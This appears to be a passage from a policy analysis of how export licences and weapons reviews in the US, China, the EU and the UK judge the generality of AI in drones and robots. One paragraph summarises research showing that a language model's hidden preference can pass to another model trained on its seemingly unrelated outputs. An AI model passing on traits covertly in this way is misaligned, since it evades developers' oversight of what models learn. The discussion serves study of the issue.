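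If a Chinese company compressed a model of 2 trillion parameters into one of 4 billion and installed it in a security robot, the large-model entry would not apply to the robot, according to the ministry, even though the customer would receive the smaller model's weights inside it. Akin also reports that, in the ministry's view, products made with the listed technologies are not themselves controlled, though other export rules for drones or robots may still apply. The spokesperson did not say how small a model must be to count as "lightweight". The spokesperson was also speaking only about large models, so it is less clear how the rules would treat a robot that falls under the draft's separate entries for AI agents.

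The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep Chinese companies' technical secrets in China, which is how ChinaTalk mainly interprets the entries on leading models. A compressed copy in a robot reveals less than the original weights and training code. But the exemption would undermine a rule meant to limit what robots can do, because it covers the models that run on them.

Openly available models leave a similar gap. The Chinese draft exempts AI technology that is already public, and the American control exempted published weights. Perlo and colleagues mention that open resources from Physical Intelligence and the Chinese robot maker Unitree may speed up technical progress. An exporter could build on an open general model, and neither rule would have covered that model, whatever its size.

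### Breadth of tasks

The EU AI Act comes closest to defining generality directly. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. But it sets no minimum number of tasks and gives no test for when two tasks are distinct. The example drone's detector could count as doing either one task (recognising vehicles) or eight. This ambiguity matters more for a robot with perhaps a dozen abilities than for a chatbot, which is general however its tasks are counted.

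The definition also applies to each model separately rather than to the robot as a whole. Suppose a warehouse robot has forty small networks, such as one for opening doors and another for reading labels, and ordinary code chooses between them. None of the forty is a general-purpose model, but the robot can do far more than most machines that run on one. The word "competently" is also open to interpretation. If a robot succeeds at unfamiliar tasks half the time, a buyer might reasonably call it incompetent at them, while a verifier would want those tasks on the list.

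The Act does not cover armed drones, including the example drone, because it excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover a robot that guards a shopping centre. If an army lends a patrol robot to a civilian airport, the exclusion no longer applies to that use. A company that sells the same general model to both warehouse operators and weapons makers still has duties for the model, because its purpose is not exclusively military. Those duties mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the largest models, risk assessment, and they do not include getting a licence.

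Announcement No. 48 addresses breadth in its entries on AI agents. Akin lists restrictions on technologies for task planning, tool use, cooperation among agents and game-theoretic decisions that meet set thresholds. High-performance agents for highly sensitive settings, including defence, would be banned from export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal says the thresholds cover how deeply an agent carries out a task, its accuracy, its success rate and its ability to operate other systems, and that a product is not restricted merely because it has agent functions.

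Planning and tool use have more to do with how general a robot is than the number of weights in its model does. But success thresholds measure how well an agent performs, not how wide a range of tasks it can take on. A planner that only schedules patrols could score very highly, while one that attempts any errand could fall below the threshold because it fails at many.

A related fault in the draft's top-ten criterion is that it could restrict a narrow model that is excellent at one job. A model qualifies by ranking highly in any of several respects, including specialised ability and how often people use it. ChinaTalk notes that the draft names no ranking body and that rankings often disagree. A model could also drop out of the top ten, and so out of the rule, because competitors improved, even if its own weights had not changed.

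### Inputs and outputs

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a more practical test to the Act's definition. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and either can generate language or can generate images or video from text. The guidelines allow exceptions for models that meet both conditions but do only a narrow job, such as turning speech into text.

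The robot model in the calculation above would miss the compute condition by about half. If its maker trained a larger version that passed, whether that version also met the language condition would depend on its design. A model that writes "pick up the plate" before moving can generate language, at least in a limited way, even though the robot's owner may never see the sentence. Another model could do the same housework by turning the picture and the instruction directly into joint movements, without producing any words.

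For most robots, outputs are a poor guide to general capability. A quadcopter's computer sends commands to the same four motors whether the drone is mapping a field or chasing someone. An office robot uses the same joints to open a door and search a bag.

The inputs a robot accepts are better evidence of how general it is. A robot that accepts any sentence and acts on it is hard to call narrow. The lack of such an input is weaker evidence that a robot is narrow, because its maker can convert one instruction in advance, store the result, and remove the part that reads text, as with the detector that accepts any text label. An inspector would then find a robot that performs one task and takes no requests, even though its remaining weights might be identical to those of the general version.

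### China's controls on legged robots

Regulators can also set thresholds for a robot's size and physical performance instead of assessing its AI. From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters will need a licence for many legged robots under Announcement No. 63, issued on 30 November. HK01's *商務部對腿式機械人實施出口管制* (2026) lists seven thresholds for robots that walk on feet, and meeting any one of them is enough to require a licence. They include a weight of 80 kg with the battery, a speed of 20 km/h, a range of 15 km, a jump of 60 cm and a climb of 30 cm. The movement thresholds are higher for robots with wheels on their legs.

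The thresholds do not include the number of tasks a robot can perform. A machine that only walks a fixed route needs a licence if it can climb a 30 cm step, while a lighter and slower one with a foundation model may not. The advantage is that anyone with a scale and a tape measure can check much of the list. Exporters whose robots fall just below the thresholds must give the exact figures on the customs form, and customs can hold a shipment if the figures look doubtful. Companies have no comparable figure to report for generality.

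Announcement No. 63 covers some of the AI separately. Exporters will need licences for software that collects data and trains models, and for technology that makes decisions about tasks, if it is specifically for legged robots. These controls apply to all legged robots, including those below the seven thresholds. But a foundation model that can also control wheeled robots and factory arms is arguably not specific to legged ones. If officials read the wording that way, these controls would cover a model built only for legged robots but not a more general one.

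### RAND's ban on general AI in robot controllers

The RAND paper by Vermeer and colleagues is more direct than any of these rules. One of its sample policies would allow only narrow AI in robot controllers and keep out artificial general intelligence. The main reason is the damage that hijacked robots could do. An attacker who takes over a robot gains the same abilities that make it useful to its owner, and so can do much more with a humanoid that walks, grips and plans than with a robot vacuum cleaner. A flaw common to many robots could let an attacker take over all of them at once.

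Vermeer and colleagues also borrow the computer security principle of least functionality, under which a system should have only the functions its job requires. A robot that doesn't need to handle objects should have no hands, and its computer should be no more powerful than its task needs. The maker would have to justify each extra ability, and the verifier would no longer have to search for abilities the maker hadn't mentioned. The maker of the example drone would have to explain why a 50 MB detector needs 16 GB of memory.

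Besides the problems of loopholes and sheer numbers, Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that malicious builders could ignore a ban. Governments and companies would also first have to agree that a ban is necessary, even though capable robots may do more good than harm in most settings. They conclude that broad bans are unlikely to be desirable or feasible outside the most sensitive combinations of robot and place. They most clearly favour a ban on generally capable, weaponised robots in civilian hands, and they accept that armed forces might still be allowed such machines. The paper therefore offers only indirect support for a rule that an army's drones must be narrow.

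The wording also leaves a large gap between the AI it would ban and the AI it would permit, and today's robot foundation models fall into it. A model that can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen cannot write a legal brief, so a maker could argue that it isn't artificial general intelligence. A regulator could reply that a model with so many household skills isn't specialised. Most of the robots that a licensing office would find difficult to judge are in this gap.

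### A narrow controller made by a general model

Vermeer and colleagues would allow a general model to produce the narrow controller that goes into the robot. Another of their sample policies would forbid a general model to build or download robot controllers without direct human authorisation and supervision. Together, the policies seem to let a general model make the controller if a person approves and oversees the work.

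Suppose the maker of the example drone used a large general model to label a million thermal pictures and then trained the 25-million-parameter detector on those labels. The finished detector is the same size as before, takes only pictures and outputs eight scores. It would count as narrow on all four measures. If the general model stays at the factory, an attacker who captures the drone does not get it. The permission is reasonable for RAND's main concern, which is hijacking.

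The general model, however, widens the drone's capability scope, because it makes the drone much cheaper to modify. Without the model, anyone who wanted the drone to find people would need a large set of labelled thermal pictures of them, which takes time and money to produce. The model can produce those labels within days, and the maker can then train a second detector on them. Two identical drones could therefore differ in scope because only one owner has a good labelling model. Since capable vision models are freely available, a verifier would be wise to assume that every owner has one.

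A small model can also learn more than its maker intended. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a language model with a preference, such as a fondness for owls, generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists acquired the preference, although the numbers had no visible connection to it. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so the problem is unlikely in a vehicle detector trained on another model's labels. It is more plausible when a company trims a general robot model down to a specialised one, because the two have a common origin.

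Vermeer and colleagues also want the permitted controller to be flexible enough to handle unexpected situations, for example by finding a new route around an obstacle. A drone that can only avoid obstacles is still narrow by ordinary standards. A patrol robot that has to deal with locked doors, broken lifts and people in its way needs something closer to general problem-solving, and Vermeer and colleagues do not say how much of this ability a narrow controller may have.

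### Human control as the condition

Others would permit both narrow and general AI in weapons, as long as some relevant human control remains. Lord Houghton, a member of the UK House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, described this view in a question to witnesses at a June 2023 hearing, recorded in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He saw strong arguments for it, but said a weapon with superintelligence would not be permissible because people could not understand what it did. A ship defending itself in an obvious battle might have almost full autonomy, he said. With general AI, the open question was how much effective control people should keep.

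General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of the UK's Joint Forces Command, did not endorse the division into three kinds of AI. He said that artificial general intelligence, able to do any task better than a person, was still some time away. He said human control was essential for now because machines make mistakes, but he could conceive of a weapon reliable enough to change that. Tsvetelina van Benthem, an international law researcher at Oxford, pointed out that the law of armed conflict does not use the terms "artificial intelligence" or "human control". It imposes specific duties, such as those on choosing targets, and she thought it better to work from these than from a general requirement of control when states disagree about what control means.

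This position and RAND's address different problems, so they conflict less than they seem to. Lord Houghton asked whether a military may lawfully use a weapon that works as intended, while Vermeer and colleagues worry about robots that someone else has taken over. Requiring an operator to confirm each strike can prevent a mistaken attack, but not if an intruder has removed the confirmation step. Using narrow AI limits what the intruder can do, although a drone with narrow AI can still attack the wrong truck.

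Deverell's answer suggests that generality would matter even under human control, because it makes a weapon's limits harder to describe. He believed that what a weapon can and cannot do could be set out clearly enough for a commander to use it with a low risk of error. That is realistic for a drone that recognises eight kinds of vehicle, but for one that acts on any instruction in ordinary language, the list of what it cannot do would be long and mostly guesswork.

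No government appears to have a licence class in force that certifies a robot or drone as narrow. The nearest equivalent is in the European Commission's guidelines, which exclude models that do only a narrow job from the duties for general-purpose models. The developer first judges whether its model qualifies, and no authority issues a certificate to confirm this.

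## What an export licence relies on

No government certifies drones as narrow, so officials who license one for export rely on other limits. They can limit it by its design purpose (what its developers built it for), its permitted use (what the buyer may do with it) or its intrinsic performance (what it can physically do, whoever owns it). They need records made during development to establish design purpose, statements from the buyer to establish permitted use, and measurements to establish performance.

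The three grounds can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. Suppose a company develops a camera drone for filming weddings and an army buys it to direct artillery. The drone's design purpose is peaceful but its use is military, and its flight time is the same in both jobs. American officials use all three grounds, sometimes in one regulation.

### The "specially designed" test

Many Munitions List entries cover an item only if it is "specially designed" for some purpose. The full definition, in the eCFR's *Specially designed* (2026), has one part that sets out which items qualify and another that excludes some of them.

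The military list covers an item if development has given it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions in the relevant entry. The regulation gives the example of an underwater vehicle for divers that can dock with a submarine. Parts, accessories and software are covered more easily, because they only need to be for use in or with a military item on the list.

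A part, accessory or piece of software then gets out if any one of these is true:

- The State Department has already determined that it belongs under the Commerce Department's rules.
- It is a screw, spring, wire or similar small item.
- It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as something used in a product that has reached production and is not on the Munitions List.
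- Its developers knew that it would go into both listed and unlisted products.
- Its developers made it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

These exceptions do not apply to a complete drone. The example drone's developers gave it a mount and a firing circuit for a warhead, so it comes under VIII(a)(5), which covers unmanned aircraft specially designed to incorporate a military item from the list.

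The drone's components can be classified differently. Entry VIII(h)(17) covers mission computers specially designed for listed aircraft. If the drone's 16 GB computer is a standard module that warehouse robots also use, it probably falls outside the entry as a general-purpose product, but a board that the maker designed for this drone does not. The case for excluding the detector is weaker than for the standard module, because the maker trained the detector on military vehicles for use in an armed drone.

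The regulation doesn't mention neural networks. According to an article for companies in the National Law Review (2026), their weights may count as technical data, a legal category that includes information needed to design, build, operate or modify military items. The article adds that officials are unlikely to treat AI that identifies targets or guides weapons as separable from the weapon. A cautious maker would follow this advice, although it comes from practitioners and isn't a ruling.

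Suppose the maker replaces the detector with an open-vocabulary one that another company developed for any kind of camera. The new detector can recognise far more, including people, and is more likely to qualify for the general-purpose exception. A robot foundation model developed for factory arms, delivery robots and drones would be similarly likely to qualify. If the maker retrained either model on pictures of tanks, the retrained version would be a new product with a military purpose and would be much less likely to qualify.

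The exception makes sense for batteries and circuit boards, which a foreign army can buy anywhere. It works oddly for software, because the breadth that worries a verifier is also evidence that the developers had no military product in mind. The complete drone still needs a licence whichever detector it carries, but the more general detector could be easier to export by itself to a buyer who already has a drone.

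### Records from the time of development

An exporter who relies on either of the last two exceptions needs documents that date from the item's development and together prove the claim. These can include early design papers, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications, and contracts. Without them, the exporter cannot use the exception, even if the claim is true. Deliberately not asking who will buy the product does not protect a developer, because "knowledge" in this test includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts.

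A note at the end of Category XII of the Munitions List (eCFR text) applies similar reasoning to sensors. It concerns entries for equipment specially designed for a "military end user", such as systems for reconnaissance and target detection, stabilised infrared cameras and some lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police, government intelligence organisations and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses, but would not normally include a company that guards shopping centres.

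Under the note, a sensor is not specially designed for a military end user if its developers knew that both military and other users would use it, or if they had no particular user in mind. A firm that classifies its own product must show this with documents written during development. If the State Department decides, it may also use later information about what the developers knew. A firm that has lost its early papers but has years of sales to fire brigades therefore has a reason to ask the department to decide.

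A firm may need records to conclude by itself that its product wasn't specially designed for a military end user. Suppose two firms make thermal cameras with built-in vehicle detectors, using identical hardware and weights, and both had fire brigades and armies in mind from the start. The firm that kept a marketing plan naming both groups can reach that conclusion, but the firm that kept nothing can't do so by itself.

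Keeping such records also costs money. One commenter on the State Department's revision of Category XII, which took effect on 31 December 2016, argued that export compliance puts small businesses at a substantial cost disadvantage (*Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*). The department accepted the comment and pointed to its increased outreach.

Development records suit products that change slowly. A thermal camera may stay in production for ten years with few changes, but a maker can retrain a detector every month, and a marketing plan for the first version is poor evidence about object classes added in the twelfth. Even complete records show only what people knew and wanted, so they would help a verifier find out whether the maker intended the network to recognise people, but not whether the finished network can do so.

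### From self-classification to a licence

The maker of the example drone first classifies it without any official involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs dual-use controls, tells exporters in its *Specially Designed FAQs* to check the Munitions List first and turn to the Commerce list only if the item isn't there. An exporter may have to apply a "specially designed" test up to three times, once under the State Department's rules and twice under Commerce's. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), exporters check an item against the Munitions List by finding the right category from its general characteristics and then matching its particular characteristics and functions to an entry.

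The maker works from its specifications, design history and development contracts. The drone is armed, so this step is easy. It fits VIII(a)(5) and also VIII(a)(16), which covers armed aircraft. An asterisk marks VIII(a)(5) as significant military equipment, which adds a form for the buyer to sign.

Suppose the maker also wants to sell an unarmed version to a foreign border service. It removes the warhead mount and the firing circuit but leaves the camera, the computer and the detector. The maker is no longer sure which department is responsible. The eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction* sets out a procedure for the State Department to decide, in cases of doubt, whether an item is on the Munitions List.

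To request a commodity jurisdiction determination, the maker submits Form DS-4076. According to the eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* (2026), officials consider the item's form, fit, function and performance, and the history of its design, development and use. They also consider specifications and data from brochures and similar documents. The State Department consults the Departments of Defense and Commerce and gives a preliminary response within 10 working days of a complete request. If there is no final decision after 45 days, the maker can ask for faster processing. The maker can appeal first to a deputy assistant secretary, who has 30 days to answer, and then to an assistant secretary.

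The officials may learn about the detector only from a line in the brochure such as "recognises eight classes of military vehicle". They can consider other relevant data, but the procedure does not require anyone to run the detector on pictures of people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commodity Jurisdiction* explains that the decision identifies the proper licensing authority and is not a licence, so even a favourable decision doesn't let the maker ship anything.

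If the unarmed version goes to Commerce, its design purpose matters again. Drones specially designed for military use that are not on the Munitions List fall under a stricter entry, 9A610.a. According to Steptoe, an American law firm, the department's August 2026 guidance is that an exporter should review a drone for this entry if someone designed or modified it for a military customer by adding even one minor feature that a civil version would not have. If the border service counts as a military customer, the eight classes of military vehicle look like such a feature.

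An open-vocabulary detector that the maker also installs in its farm drones would not be an added military feature. However, Commerce refers exporters to a list of military end uses, which includes drones capable of military reconnaissance, surveillance or combat support. It also accepts that other capabilities could bring a drone under the entry, but has not said which ones.

The armed version needs a State Department licence, and the maker must register with the department before applying. The eCFR's *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles* (2026) lists what goes into the application. The main document is Form DSP-5, and the maker must fill in every block. The maker attaches the purchase order or contract and a certification by a company official with legal authority to sign. The rules also recommend including technical data or brochures. If the sale is worth $500,000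 or more and the drones are for a foreign country's armed forces, the maker must also declare political contributions, fees and commissions.

The listed documents do not include the weights, the training data or the results of an out-of-scope test, which checks whether a system can do something other than its declared task. They also leave out military test reports, which matter more for approval to field a weapon. The department can require all pertinent documentation about the transaction, so an official who suspected that the drone could find people could ask for more. But the official would first need a reason to suspect this, and would be relying on a file written mostly by the maker.

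### What the buyer signs

Because the example drone is significant military equipment, the application also needs Form DSP-83, the nontransfer and use certificate. The foreign buyer, the end user and the applicant sign it, and the State Department will not issue the licence until it has the completed form. If the end user is a private company, the department may ask that company's government to sign too.

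The buyer promises not to re-export or resell the drones, or pass them to anyone else, without written approval. Before applying for the licence, the maker must check all readily available information to establish the specific end user, end use and destination. The maker also prints a warning on the invoice that the buyer may not transfer the drones without permission, even after building them into something else.

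These promises mostly concern who has the drone and where. Suppose the buyer keeps the drone, gathers thermal pictures of people and retrains the detector to find them. The drone is still in the right country with the right army. The buyer needs written approval for any end use other than the one on the licence, so whether this retraining needs approval depends on how the licence describes the end use. Under a licence for "recognition of eight classes of military vehicle", finding people is plainly a new use, but if the stated use is "use by the armed forces", the buyer can argue that nothing has changed.

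The State Department's rules cover gains in capability when hardware crosses a border. An exporter needs no licence to send parts worth up to $500 to support a drone it exported earlier, unless the parts enhance the drone's capability. If a buyer returns a drone to the United States for an upgrade that changes its basic performance, the maker generally needs a new DSP-5 licence to send it back.

Remote help may also need permission. According to the National Law Review, helping foreigners to design, optimise or integrate a targeting system can count as a "defense service", even if nobody sends a file. A maker without approval could therefore break the law by emailing new weights to the buyer or coaching the buyer's engineers through retraining on a video call. Retraining is harder to control when the buyer's engineers do it themselves with a freely available model, because there may be no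 shipment, file transfer or call for American officials to discover.

### The American and Chinese drone rules

Export rules based on measured performance avoid the need to judge anyone's intentions. In the second half of 2026 the United States and China both revised their rules on dual-use drones and chose the same main threshold, three hours of flight. The American rule, which took effect on 13 August, raised the threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes of endurance and stopped using wind-gust tolerance as a measure (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). China's Announcement No. 49, issued in October, has been in force since 18 November. The table sets out the main provisions. Those for the American rule come from Steptoe, and most of those for the Chinese rule come from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

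| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance of three hours or more | National security controls apply | Exporters need authorisation |
| Endurance from 30 minutes to under three hours | No licence for most destinations if range is under 300 km and the drone has no listed sensitive equipment | If the drone can also fly in gusts of 46.3 km/h, exporters file information before each shipment and receive a certificate |
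| Control equipment | National security controls on related software and technology end below three hours of endurance | Exporters need authorisation for autopilots specially designed for drones and for certain radio equipment, including equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft |
| Users | Military end-use and end-user controls remain for drones below three hours | Holders of general licences report every six months |

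The United States has dropped gust tolerance as a measure, but China still uses it for drones that fly for less than three hours. Global Times reports it as an extra condition that such drones must meet to fall under China's rule. An opinion piece by an engineer in the same newspaper (Global Times, 2026) words it as if gust tolerance alone could bring a drone under the rule, so an exporter would want to check the official text.

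If the unarmed version of the example drone flies for 40 minutes at 54 km/h, it covers 36 km. That is well under both the three-hour and the 300 km limits in the American rule, so it would need no licence for most destinations. But its thermal camera may be on the list of sensitive equipment, which also includes certain lasers and navigation instruments. If so, national security controls would apply to the whole drone, however short its flights. Replacing the detector with a robot foundation model would not trigger these controls.

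In commentary that Steptoe quotes, Commerce says the sensor condition is meant to stop adversaries from buying cheap drones with "high-performance, easily-removable payloads". The same reasoning could apply to a restricted AI model, because a buyer can copy unprotected weights from a drone's memory more easily than unscrew its camera. But the listed sensitive items that Steptoe describes are sensors, lasers and navigation equipment.

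The American rule covers software indirectly, through the drone it is associated with. Commerce removed the national security controls on software associated with drones that fall below the new line, but kept weaker anti-terrorism controls. The stricter controls no longer apply to flight software specific to a drone that flies for two hours, but they could apply to the same code if the drone's battery lasted four hours. The number of things the software can recognise or do doesn't affect which controls apply.

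China's rule comes somewhat closer to covering the AI, since an autopilot is a controller. But the entry covers autopilots specially designed for drones, and a simple one that holds altitude fits that description better than a general model that can also fly a drone. Another entry, on drones with spraying systems of more than 80 litres, does mention autonomy. It covers a drone that is built to accept such a system but doesn't have one fitted only if the drone is also capable of autonomous flight control and navigation.

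The threshold of ten aircraft per ground station is an indirect measure of autonomy, because one person cannot steer eleven drones by hand. But the entry covers radio equipment, so it may miss aircraft that coordinate among themselves without a ground station controlling them all. It would also cover a light show in which 500 drones follow pre-planned paths, if the aircraft and the radio meet the rule's other conditions. Neither country's rule sets a limit on a model's size, training compute or range of tasks. China's separate draft on AI exports, Announcement No. 48, deals with large models and agents.

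Both governments also still rely on statements about users. American exporters may need a licence for a short-range drone if they know that it is for a military buyer in certain countries. In China, general licences cover repeated exports, and their holders must report on these exports every six months and again in the last 30 days before the licence expires. The reports give the date, item category, model number, quantity, mode of trade, country, importer, end user, end use, transport route and customs port. They could help officials notice that a farm supplier has ordered 4,000 drones, but would not reveal a software update that changed what the drones can find.

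In June, China's customs administration also began to require exporters to disclose whether a drone is under export control and to supply additional technical information, according to MLex's *China customs administration issues drone-export declaration requirements* (2026). The simpler procedures don't extend to every buyer, so a drone that needs only a filing for one customer can need a full review for another. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) reports that, since 5 August, officials have reviewed exports of listed drones, key components and related technologies to the United States case by case.

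### Range without operating limits

The Munitions List contains a precedent for judging a machine by what it could do instead of what its operators allow. Unmanned aircraft in Category VIII with a range of 300 km or more come under additional missile-technology controls. A note defines range as the greatest ground distance the aircraft can cover in stable flight, given its design and a full load of fuel. The calculation assumes a one-way trip at the most efficient speed and height, in a standard atmosphere with no wind and no fuel reserve. It ignores operational restrictions, the reach of the radio link and other external constraints.

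Take an armed fixed-wing drone that can fly for five hours at 70 km/h. Its operators always bring it home, which limits it to places within 175 km. Its radio link works out to 50 km, and its manual forbids flights beyond 40 km. Its range under the note is none of these:

5 hours × 70 km/h = 350 km

The drone therefore exceeds the 300 km threshold, even if nobody ever flies it 100 km from its base. Fitting a smaller fuel tank would change that result, because the tank is part of the design, but printing a stricter manual or fitting a weaker radio would not.

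A similar argument applies to AI:

1. An export control should take account of what a buyer could do with a machine, including what the seller forbids.
2. A restriction that the buyer can lift does not change what the buyer could do.
3. Buyers can lift many of the software limits on a drone's AI, such as a list of permitted labels or a setting that requires an operator's confirmation.
4. Officials should therefore judge the AI with those limits removed, as they judge an aircraft's range.

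The list offers good support for starting from what a buyer could do. Category IV has almost the same range note for rockets, so the approach isn't limited to aircraft. But the same regulations also refer throughout to design purpose and permitted use, and there officials give weight to what people intend and promise. The range notes show that governments sometimes judge by maximum capability, but not that they always should.

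The claim about lifting restrictions explains the notes well, since a buyer can ignore a manual or replace a radio. But the drafters gave no reason for leaving such restrictions out, and may just have wanted to compare all aircraft on the same terms. The wording also refers to "external" constraints, and a setting in the drone's own software is arguably internal. A maker could say that a list of permitted labels is part of the design, like the fuel tank.

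Another definition on the Munitions List partly answers that objection. In Category I, a firearm counts as fully automatic if it fires automatically, is designed to, or "can readily be restored" to do so. The drafters therefore disregarded a limit inside the machine, at least when someone could easily undo it. But they did not specify how much work "readily" allows, and restoring an old ability is different from adding a new one.

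How easily buyers can remove software limits depends on the drone. A confirmation step is easy to remove if it is in a settings file, but not if it is built into the firing circuit.

Removing limits is also different from adding abilities. Officials who calculate range assume a full tank, but not that the buyer will fit a bigger one. By the same reasoning, they could ignore the confirmation setting and still find that the drone's original detector recognises only eight classes of vehicle, because it would need retraining to find people. An open-vocabulary detector is harder to classify. It can look for people once someone adds the label, which is closer to removing a limit than to adding an ability. So even if officials accept the argument, it does not cover the part of capability scope that takes retraining.

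A more basic objection is that there is no agreed measure of how many different things a robot can do, as there is for range. Two engineers with the same specifications will calculate nearly the same range, and anyone can compare it with 300 km. But if one tester tries 20 tasks on a robot and another tries 200, they may reach different conclusions about it, and neither will have found everything it can do. If officials removed every software limit from a general model, they would have a long list of possible abilities instead of a number.

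Range depends on conventions too, since no real aircraft flies in a perfectly standard atmosphere with no wind and then lands with empty tanks. But engineers already agree on what distance is, so they need only fix the conditions for measuring it. Regulators could agree to test every robot on a fixed list of 50 tasks, with its software limits removed and ten attempts at each. The result would be repeatable, but it would depend largely on the choice of tasks. A drone that failed all 50 might still be good at a dangerous task that the list left out.

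The argument is more useful for particular abilities than for breadth. Officials can test whether the example drone can find people, or strike without confirmation, once the relevant settings are off, just as they can check whether a drone carries a listed thermal camera. They do not need a unit of generality for these tests, but they would have to name the abilities in advance and could miss some.

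Judging AI without its software limits would also give makers less reason to pay for them, because a maker that builds in a careful restriction would get no easier classification than a competitor that builds in none. Aircraft makers are in the same position, since limiting how far an aircraft may fly doesn't reduce the range used to classify it. To deal with this, officials could ignore the restriction when they classify the drone and then make it a condition of the licence, but they would need a way to find out whether the buyer had left it in place.

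## What approval to field a weapon relies on

An exporter can get a licence for the example drone without submitting any test results. A military fielding the same drone has more reason to test it, because its own soldiers will depend on it. Approval to field a weapon therefore relies mainly on trials, together with a legal review and the judgement of officials who accept the remaining risk.

### Which American weapons need senior review

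The example drone avoids the senior review under Directive 3000.09 because an operator selects every target. Besides such semi-autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense exempts three groups of autonomous ones:

- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment
- weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, under the same two conditions
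- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

A semi-autonomous weapon may by itself find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. The operator only has to decide which individual targets or "specific target groups" to attack. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank isn't. Just Security notes that the definition leaves unclear whether drones may search for the separate tanks if a formation scatters before the drones arrive.

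The department defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, but a semi-autonomous one by what it "is intended to" engage. The example drone therefore stays exempt even if changing a setting would let it strike without confirmation. The exemption can also depend on how crews use the weapon. A missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews fire it in a way that makes other targets unlikely to enter its view.

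Two rules limit this freedom. Commanders need senior approval to modify an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption, or to use it that way. Acquisition rules must also require a record of why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. It would be sensible to note there that the confirmation step is only a software setting, but the department does not ask for this detail.

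### What the senior reviewers check

Suppose the maker offers the American military a second version of the drone, which chooses which vehicles to target inside an area an operator drew on a map. This version needs both senior reviews. The table shows the main points officials must verify at each stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Trials have shown that the equipment, training and doctrine allow this |
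| Limits on an attack | The drone finishes within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | Operators understand the limits of its autonomy in realistic conditions |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using it account for the risks to them | Operators can use it in line with the law of war |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and reliability, and engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly |
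| Failure and tampering | The design minimises both the chance and the consequences | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

The directive contains no pass mark, such as a maximum number of wrong targets per thousand attacks. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The department aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It explicitly rejects the lowest possible risk as a standard, because a weapon that never attacked anything would meet it.

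In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so a drone that skips the senior review should still go through both.

Outsiders can read these requirements but rarely learn how a weapon met them. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers. It also noted that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The White House's June 2026 memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead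 of with external regulators, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the updated directive that the memorandum had ordered for early September, though the department may have revised the text without announcing it. Congress may also change the rules. A Senate panel has approved provisions on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anyone preparing a weapon for review should check which text applies.

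### The British rules for military AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's rules in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) apply to weapons and other defence projects that include AI, from early research to disposal. The ministry planned to review the document at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. The ministry calls many of the requirements an "aiming point" because the tools for meeting them are still in development.

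The unofficial copy of *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, includes the passages on scope. These cover software that detects, recognises and identifies objects for surveillance, which would include the example drone's detector, but not search engines or low-risk office tools. A project that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it after assessing the added risk. When the military buys a civilian robot, testers must work out how military conditions differ from those it was designed for and measure how much its performance drops.

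Each use of AI gets a risk rating, which combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. The rating determines who must approve the project:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A committee for the whole of defence, such as the one that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army |

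The ministry gives special attention to AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force. Each major organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that staff identify and manage the risks when they trade ethical concerns against military needs. Every year, the organisation's executive board sends the Second Permanent Under-Secretary an assurance statement backed by auditable evidence.

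The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended. The American range calculation for aircraft, by contrast, ignores operating restrictions. If the example drone could find people but a software lock stopped it from doing so, British officials could rate it with the lock in place. That makes sense for a military that controls its own drones and can check the lock, but it would be a poor basis for judging the same drone after capture or sale.

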